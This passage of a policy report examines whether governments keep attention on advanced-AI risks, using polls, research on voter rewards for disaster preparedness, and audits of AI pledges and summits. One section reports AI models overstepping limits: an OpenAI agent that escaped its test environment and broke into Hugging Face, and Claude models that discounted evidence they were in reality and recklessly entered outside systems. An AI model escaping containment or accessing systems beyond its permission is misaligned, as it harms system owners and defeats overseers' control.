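Public messages about innovation and the economy were associated with a 20% rise in similar messages from Congress. The estimates were 13% for ethics, a category that included safety, and about 4% for international competition, but both were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yet ethics grew from almost none of Congress's messages on AI to about half of them over the three years. People posting under #AI probably didn't cause that growth. Experts and campaigners are more likely causes, though Schiff did not test them.

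These findings are limited because people who use an AI hashtag are unlikely to be typical voters, and fewer than ten relevant messages a week from Congress is a small sample for statistical analysis. A news event could also have prompted both groups to post in the same week, and Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause and effect. Politicians' messages are also weak evidence of government action, such as votes or budgets.

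People who discuss AI may have different problems in mind. To look for such differences in Germany, researchers coded 1,035 statements from newspapers, parliamentary debates and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019, a period centred on the country's first national AI strategy. They used discourse network analysis, which maps the problems and remedies that speakers link together. Politicians, scientists and interest groups stressed somewhat different things in each setting, but their agendas showed some signs of converging.

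The researchers saw this as an early sign that a community of AI policy specialists was forming. Such a community could matter more for preparedness than the number of mentions, if Baumgartner and Jones are right that specialists continue to handle an issue after leaders lose interest. Two years of debate could not show whether the German community would last, and that community formed around a general AI strategy, years before many governments worried about frontier models.

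### Worried voters with other priorities

Polls about AI measure either concern or salience, and the two give very different impressions. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about AI. Salience is how important they say the issue is compared with others.

Concern has been rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. A separate YouGov poll that June found that 43% were concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

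Salience was much lower. As of mid-2026, only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked them to say in their own words what the country's most important problem was. Health care costs, the deficit and inflation stood out in the Pew Research Center's May survey of national problems (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Days before the November midterm elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

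AI appeared far more important to voters in other polling from the same campaign. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) cites a press release in which a House member's office said that more than half of voters considered AI a major issue. Both results can be true, because respondents can call any number of issues major but have to choose between AI and the price of food when answering an open question. The press release also came from politicians with a reason to pick a high number. The open question is probably the better guide to whether a government will keep paying for preparedness when its budget is tight.

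### The incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic said they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

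The breach was sudden and had an identifiable victim, so it comes close to what Birkland called a potential focusing event. Anthropic's cases fit the term less well because they became public over about six weeks. If Birkland is right, a debate about prevention should have followed.

Congress did become busier with AI. By 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and told it of plans for a subcommittee investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI that could compel testimony, in case they won the chamber in November. A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called him the first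 prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The breach was only one cause of this activity, and may not have been the main cause of some of it. LaCasse relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about human extinction. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who had joined Sanders on the proposed ban, responded to the same warning by demanding hearings. The resignation hardly meets Birkland's definition, since it harmed nobody. It may have had such an effect because the breach had already made the warning believable, but no available count can separate the effects of the resignation from those of the breach.

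The breach is more clearly linked to the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November. Its founders cited the OpenAI breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for Congress to understand the risks better. Seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans, which Smalley considered notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The founders promised to push bipartisan bills and to quickly gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress after an incident.

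Those briefings could add a little capacity. But the launch of the caucus is good evidence of attention and very little else, because a caucus is an informal group that cannot compel testimony or spend public money, and this one has 26 members, or 6% of the House.

Fewer than five full months separate the end of July from early December, or about eight months if the test begins with Claude Mythos in April. The hearing counts stop at the end of 2025 and the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied stop in January 2026, so the standard measures don't yet cover either period. An election campaign was also under way, OpenAI was urging Congress to pass safety legislation, and some members of Congress had been talking about loss of control since at least the previous summer. The timing fits a focusing event, but a fair test needs hearing counts from before and after July, and preferably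 a quieter period to compare them with.

### Will the window close quickly?

Some campaigners who brief ministers think the 2026 window for government action will be short. They report that officials began to take AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously because of Claude Mythos, but that many did not extend their concern to other risks and some suspected marketing hype. The campaigners also cite the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7% raised something like loss of control and under 1% discussed extinction or human disempowerment, even though the submissions came from organisations that had chosen to take part in a consultation on AI. The campaigners can use a closing window to argue for funding, but the figures do suggest that attention to severe risks is not well established.

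The opposing argument is that a steady supply of new models will keep attention high. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. Voters' concern is also rising, and politicians say they hear about it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was consistently among voters' top issues, "if not the top issue". That looks exaggerated for the country as a whole, given the priorities Saad reported, but Foster may well be describing the people who come to talk to a congressman known for his interest in AI.

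The case that attention will last is convincing for AI in general but much weaker for severe risks. Hearings stayed frequent through 2025 without help from the White House, and a stream of new products and growing worry about jobs should help sustain interest. But hearings could focus on jobs for years without anyone asking how developers contain their models, and Schiff found a clear link between public and congressional attention only when people posted about AI in general or its economic side. A better sign of lasting attention would be members of the new caucus still asking about containment in the spring of 2027, after several months without another breach.

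## Experiments and election data on whether preparation is rewarded

Members of Congress would find it easier to keep asking about AI containment in a quiet year if voters rewarded them for it. No election has yet tested whether voters would. The closest evidence is about floods, droughts and pensions, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

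In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each election. They divided the money into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties could not distort the result, and adjusted for national swings and each county's previous vote.

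When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal budgets fit these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why preparedness spending won no votes. One was that voters might not know which president to thank for a flood wall that took ten years to build, but projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either. Bigger projects did no better than small ones. The recipient did matter for relief spending, as money paid directly to individuals won votes, while money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness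 money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether direct preparedness payments would be popular. The relief result is discouraging for AI preparation, because funding a testing institute does not put money in voters' hands.

### What a dollar of preparedness saved

A widely repeated estimate that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage comes from the same data. Healy and Malhotra estimated how damage in a county changed with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They controlled for earlier damage because money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, where the next few years are usually milder regardless of spending. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the following cycle.

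Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single four-year cycle. A flood wall keeps working after that, so the final estimate includes savings in later cycles, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear. This brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

Preparedness plausibly reduced damage, but the amount is very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 per cycle, or $3 to $27 in total. The calculation also applies the percentage to damage across the whole country, although about two-thirds of counties got no preparedness money in any one cycle, so a 1% increase would give them no extra protection. Officials also chose where to spend, so a county that won grants may have been improving its building standards at the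 same time. As Healy and Malhotra point out, $15 is an average, and if governments pay for the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less. The estimate is about things like levees and fire training, and no comparable record of AI damage exists from which to calculate one for testing models.

### Gratitude after the Elbe flood

Even when voters reward a government for disaster relief, the effect fades. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded parts of eastern Germany, about a month before a federal election that most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund.

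Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared the change in the party's vote in the 29 flooded districts with the change elsewhere. The comparison is credible because the party's vote had changed almost identically in the two groups between 1994 and 1998. They estimate that the flood response raised the party's vote in the flooded districts by about 7 percentage points in 2002. Roughly a quarter of that gain, about 2 points, remained in 2005, and by 2009 they could no longer reliably detect any gain.

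Bechtel and Hainmueller regard this as an upper limit because the aid was very large, was easy to credit to the government and arrived just before the election. They measured only how voters responded to relief. A minister who funds AI preparedness, which few voters will ever notice, can probably expect a smaller electoral reward.

### Evidence that voters do reward prevention

Gilens and colleagues object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but never asked people what they wanted. Voters can reward a flood wall only if they hear about it, and relief after a storm gets far more coverage. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When respondents had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most wanted more spending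 on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief, and supporters of prevention often brought it up in their own words before the survey mentioned it.

People can tell a pollster this without committing to anything, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Healy and Malhotra describe one of these, from 2006, in which Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. It won easily even in counties that would gain little from it. But this was a year after Hurricane Katrina, and such support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection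 as their top concern. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large drop.

Researchers have interpreted the same survey answers in opposite ways. Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino discussed this result in terms of opposition to long-term investment. Gilens and colleagues interpreted it as support, because 48% is far more than the share that American governments spend on preparedness.

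The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because survey respondents are told what each candidate spent and voters on a ballot measure decide on prevention as a separate question. Voters in an ordinary election get neither that information nor a separate vote, so they could sincerely favour prevention and still give a president no credit for it.

For an experiment reported in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) interviewed people in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Respondents chose between two invented candidates for parliament whose efforts on preparedness and relief, and the results of those efforts, varied at random. They rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked. Hartmann concludes that voters doubt that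 preparedness will work. Hartmann found no evidence that suspicion of corruption caused this doubt, which counts somewhat against models in which voters see prevention spending as a sign of dishonesty. Each respondent made the choice six times, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed seemed more willing to reward it.

There is also some evidence that voters reward preparation in real elections. Hartmann reports that in Brazil the president's party gained votes from preparedness spending after droughts, though less, and less consistently, than from relief. In the late 1990s, a US federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, although they could not rule out other causes.

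### Impatience or distrust

Voters may still refuse to pay for benefits that are decades away. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested whether distrust explains this better than impatience, the usual explanation. In 2008 they told a national sample of Americans that Social Security, the federal pension programme, would eventually run short of money, and proposed modest tax rises and benefit cuts now to avoid larger ones later. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the crisis was five years away, and others read that it was forty.

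*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013) reports that support was nearly 20 percent higher in the five-year version. The delay mattered only to respondents with little trust in government, whereas simple impatience should have put off trusting respondents too. The gap also shrank when the researchers assured people that the reform would be easy to carry out. They found little sign that respondents cared less about the future or expected to be dead by then.

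This is good evidence that uncertainty matters, because the researchers assigned the reassurance at random. The evidence on trust is weaker, since trusting people may differ from distrustful ones in other ways. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard survey methods also tend not to separate a dislike of waiting from a dislike of risk. Still, in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) likewise found only a slight preference for quicker rewards when they asked about policies whose benefits arrive after several elections.

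Jacobs and Matthews (2017) later argued in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits believable. Their follow-up surveys found people more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a stated purpose. Voters have good reason to doubt such promises about AI. Someone asked to fund ten years of model testing might remember that President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI.

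### Getting legislators to listen

Officials may misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Advocates therefore have to persuade legislators as well as voters. One field experiment tested how to get legislators' attention on AI.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. The emails offered information about AI and a place at a webinar in December 2021, and each office received one of six versions at random, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some versions told a story, including one, summarised by The Living Library, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because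 of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and the control versions described only the think tank. Each version also presented AI either as a technological competition or as an ethical problem.

The researchers counted clicks on links, registrations and attendance. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and competitive versions did equally well. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more strongly. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a parallel set of five trials on substance use, in which researchers sent lawmakers between 5,946 and 11,212 emails per trial.

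Random assignment makes the effect on engagement convincing, but clicking a link takes a staff member a few seconds and commits the legislator to nothing. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures that measured legislators' public positions on bills. Expertise from lobbyists had no detectable effect on those positions, but the same expertise did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. This suggests that a legislature with its own technical staff may be easier to inform about AI than one that depends on outside campaigners.

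### What turns AI into a party issue

Legislators who pay attention may still split along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, taken in late 2021 and early 2022, with studies of four state AI laws. In the survey, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about particular uses. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

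The most worrying gap for preparedness was in support for increasing the government's own AI expertise, which was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. However, only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, and roughly 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so any single Democratic percentage could easily be off by 15 points. The unanimous committee vote for the federal testing centre also suggests that Republicans will accept some government capacity of this kind.

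Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can cause a party split: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the bill falls into. Colorado illustrates the last two. In 2021 its legislature passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, after insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups and no academics testified. A year later some Republicans backed stricter rules on facial recognition. Six academics supported that bill, and it covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming another fight about policing. In Idaho, a Republican sponsor won unanimous support for a law on software that helps decide who is released before trial. He or she had dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement for transparency.

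All of these laws passed, so they cannot show how often party conflict kills a bill. They also date from before ChatGPT and concerned everyday uses of AI. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some agreement on mild rules is a "pseudo-consensus" that will end once someone proposes stronger ones. That could easily happen with frontier AI, where a power to block companies' models would burden them far more than a testing centre, which requires little of them.

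### From floods to AI

Floods are unusually easy to study because they are frequent and local. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's county-election observations, the county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more of damage in the previous three years. There is almost no election data on severe AI harm. A team that tests frontier models protects every county at once, so researchers could not repeat the county comparison even after a disaster. They could still adapt Hartmann's experiment to candidates who had funded AI testing, which would at least show whether voters value testing when they know it worked.

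Voters give little credit for shared benefits they do not notice. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI preparedness, because almost all of its benefits are of this kind. Malawians could judge flood defences every rainy season, but voters may see an AI response plan work only once, or never.

Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as an exception. The American government invested heavily in it after the attacks of September 2001, perhaps too heavily, and passengers can see it. Governments that want credit for acting on AI may similarly favour visible measures over less visible ones such as rehearsing how to shut down a data centre.

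Voters can also punish failure. The federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief after Katrina, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that coverage of the botched early response outweighed the money. Fear of a similar failure could lead officials to prepare for an AI disaster even if they expect no reward, but only if they think the disaster might happen while they are in office.

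## Checks on whether AI pledges were kept

Officials who expect no reward from voters for preparing for advanced AI can still promise to prepare, because promises are easy to make. Since 2023, governments have set themselves AI tasks with deadlines, obtained pledges from companies and signed joint declarations. Outsiders have checked only some of these promises, usually by seeing whether a document exists, which is much easier than finding out whether a safeguard works.

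### The tasks in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was unusually easy to check because it assigned specific tasks to agencies, many with deadlines. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements. On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) said that agencies had completed on schedule every task due by then, "more than one hundred in all".

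Within their limited scope, independent checks came close to this perfect score. After 90 days the White House counted 21 completed requirements, and Stanford HAI confirmed that 19 of them (90%) were fully implemented or well advanced. The other two may also have been completed, because Stanford HAI marked a requirement "not verifiably implemented" whenever it found no conclusive public evidence apart from White House fact sheets. It accepted that national security could justify some secrecy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024. It found that agencies had fully met all of them, according to a second-hand summary, Longterm Wiki's *GAO*.

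The later tasks had less scrutiny. Stanford HAI last updated its task-by-task tracker on 18 June 2024, so the only count covering work due in the final four months of the first year is the White House's own, published six days before a presidential election.

Despite that gap, agencies did better than they had under earlier instructions. Stanford RegLab notes that assessments of two previous executive orders on AI and a 2020 statute had found "weak and inconsistent implementation". Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* observed improved compliance and reporting but called for more sustained leadership from senior officials.

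Shortly before the election, Axios (2024) predicted that agencies would have implemented most of the order before any new president could repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios it would make no sense for the winner to throw the work away and start again.

They were right about the timing, but finishing a task protected it only if it needed no further work. Three days after revoking President Biden's AI order in January 2025, President Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Published technical guidance remained available, and the federal testing centre survived. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI, but it kept the chief AI officers and the public lists of AI systems that those rules had required.

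Ongoing duties were more fragile than one-off tasks. Biden's order used emergency production powers to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this reporting regular but had not finished it when Trump took office, and the duty lapsed with the order. This was probably the biggest loss for preparedness, because a government needs new information every few months to get early warning of a dangerous model. A count of completed tasks gives a one-off report the same weight as a permanent reporting duty.

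### Scoring companies on their 2023 promises

Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel these commitments.

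Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found the commitments too vague to mark as kept or broken, so they split the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The pledge to protect unreleased models, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for model weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether only staff who need the weights can access them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

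The researchers searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each question. They gave a point only if they found enough evidence, and they ignored leaks and news reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%.

Security for model weights was the weakest area by far. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights to steal. But Meta and Nvidia, which both train large models, also scored zero.

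A company can score low even if it did the work, because it may not have disclosed it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against spies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case in China, where seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 and five others joined an updated version in July 2025. One signatory, DeepSeek, reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but never published the results, so it would have received no credit for those tests in a study like Wang and colleagues'.

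The scores can also be too generous. A company earned a point for documenting a practice, whether or not the practice worked, and the scores don't show whether it would have done the same without signing. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose models stayed behind the leaders' could keep its promise without doing anything.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have helped, because one commitment asked companies to share information through such a forum. But these companies are also rich and publish a great deal, so they would probably have scored well on any test based on public documents.

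Wang and colleagues place much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them and never required companies to report progress. The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what would count as evidence of success, assign duties according to what each company does, and require a public progress report after, for example, six months.

### The Seoul frameworks

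The next big pledge came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each was to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

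METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Its count was still 12 in December 2025. The eight that had not published one included Mistral, IBM and Samsung. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks, so later counts no longer measure the effect of the voluntary pledge alone.

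Trackers differ because they count different things:

- **Which companies.** Of the original 16 signatories, ten had published by March 2025, which is 63%. Including the four later signatories makes it 12 of 20, or 60%.
- **Drafts.** In February 2025 xAI published a document marked as a draft. It issued the final version in August, about three months after the date it had set itself. Excluding the draft brings the March figure down to 11 of 20.
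- **Dates.** Bengio and colleagues also arrive at 12 companies, but they counted those that published or updated a framework during 2025. A company that published in 2024 and changed nothing in 2025 would count for METR but not for them.
- **Content.** A strict tracker may reject a framework that never says what level of risk would be intolerable, although this was the main point of the pledge.

The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before they signed, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the 12. None of these counts measures whether companies followed their frameworks. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely learn of models that a company decided not to build.

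### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents involving AI models, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the accord and circulated the draft. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Neither company signed, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

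*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

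The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the original text had no penalties or dates. The text leaves open turning the four steps into law later. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) shows that the signatories' allies and critics already disagree about how much the accord settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

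The deadlines date from 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

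Someone in government is responsible for the accord, which was never true of the 2023 commitments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on it within the new federal task force. But the task force has 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI, so its time runs out around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the deadlines and quite possibly before any auditor has reported.

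By the recommendations of Wang and colleagues, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It covers fewer companies, nearly all of them major developers, and hiring an auditor is more specific than "empowering" a safety team. But the accord requires little public evidence. Of the five steps with dates, only the timetable for technical controls explicitly requires a company to announce anything. A company could hire a weak auditor, show the findings to its board and keep every promise without the public learning whether its controls work.

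### The summits and what outlasted them

Governments' promises to one another are even harder to score, because most of them are statements of shared concern. Their wording still shows what many governments were willing to say together.

| Summit | Wording on severe risk | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU |
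| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; no warning of catastrophe | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust"; emphasis on access and development | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

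The next summit will be in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, twelve and now sixteen.

At least one promise with a deadline lapsed. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Each company was responsible for publishing its own framework by the same summit, and most did, but no particular government was responsible for the shared thresholds.

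Other work continued with little help from the declarations. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, followed by a second in February 2026. It still covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a paid secretariat at the UK institute, so it did not depend on the interest of each summit's host.

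The international network of AI safety institutes also survived. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to set it up, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have since tested models together to compare their methods. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time. The new name may have helped to keep the United States in. But the network's work is limited by the staff and money its members' own institutes have.

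In August 2025 the UN General Assembly added two bodies with much wider membership, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. Few submissions to the first Dialogue raised severe risks, so neither body can be relied on to keep them on the agenda.

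One reading of this history is that the summits lost their original focus. Governments met at Bletchley to discuss the most dangerous models, but within 15 months they signed a statement that barely mentioned those models. Britain declined to sign it, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. The company pledges changed as well. In Seoul, companies promised to set limits on severe risk, while in New Delhi they promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

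Alternatively, the early summits may have been too narrow to last. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they have little reason to attend a meeting solely about the dangers of models built elsewhere. Their agreement would still matter in an emergency, since a runaway model could use computers anywhere. The United States also agreed to a shared text again at the New Delhi summit.

Both accounts are right about the facts, but the first matters more for preparedness. Eighty governments that endorse trustworthy AI have not agreed to do anything specific if a model escapes. The specialised work continued in smaller groups, and some of it began elsewhere. For example, during a state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

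Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) foresaw much of this before the Paris summit, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They warned that competing forums could cause political attention to wane and the agenda to drift, and that the series depended too heavily on each host's expertise and ability to organise quickly. Some of them had advised or organised earlier summits, which gave them knowledge of how the series worked but also an interest in its continuing.

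One proposal would split each summit into two tracks. The first would cover governing advanced AI. Countries with advanced AI capabilities would set its agenda, and leading companies would take part. The second would cover using AI in the public interest, and the host would invite a wider group. This would let a host such as India pursue its own priorities without pushing severe risks off the agenda.

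For continuity, the core countries would choose each host two years ahead from competing bids, with regions taking turns where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, following a multi-year roadmap. A small permanent team would carry knowledge from one summit to the next, and technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises. Velasco and colleagues considered a fully independent secretariat inside an international organisation, but preferred to start small and avoid a large bureaucracy.

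The interim meetings are the part most likely to improve follow-through, because regular meetings about old promises would have made the missing thresholds hard to ignore. The weakness of the two-track plan is that it relies on the leading AI countries wanting to discuss severe risk. A permanent team can keep the subject on the agenda but cannot make a government negotiate, and in Paris the United States did not want to discuss severe risk.

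### What went with follow-through

Promises with both a date and a named owner did better than the rest, at least among those that anyone has checked.

| Promise | Deadline | Named owner | Public score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year tasks in Biden's order | Yes | An agency | White House count; Stanford tracker until June 2024 | Over 100 reported done; 19 of the first 21 confirmed |
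| Securing model weights (2023) | No | Each company | Wang and colleagues, in 2025 | Average of 17% |
| Company frameworks (Seoul) | Paris summit | Each company | METR and others | 12 of 20 by March 2025 |
| Shared risk thresholds (Seoul) | Paris summit | Nobody in particular | None | None in the Paris statement |
| Outside auditors (2026 accord) | 31 December 2026 | Each company; a federal working group | None yet | Not yet due |

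In 2024, British ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI models without setting a date, and they have still not introduced a bill.

This is weak evidence for any general rule. There are only five promises, and they differ in much more than their deadlines. Writing a framework takes a few months of staff time, while protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is expensive and may not be fully possible. Politicians may also prefer to set dates for tasks they already expect to succeed, in which case a deadline indicates that a task is easy but does little to get it done. The earlier American directives on AI also gave agencies tasks with deadlines, with poor results. Biden's White House reported on progress every few months, so attention from the top may have mattered more than the dates.

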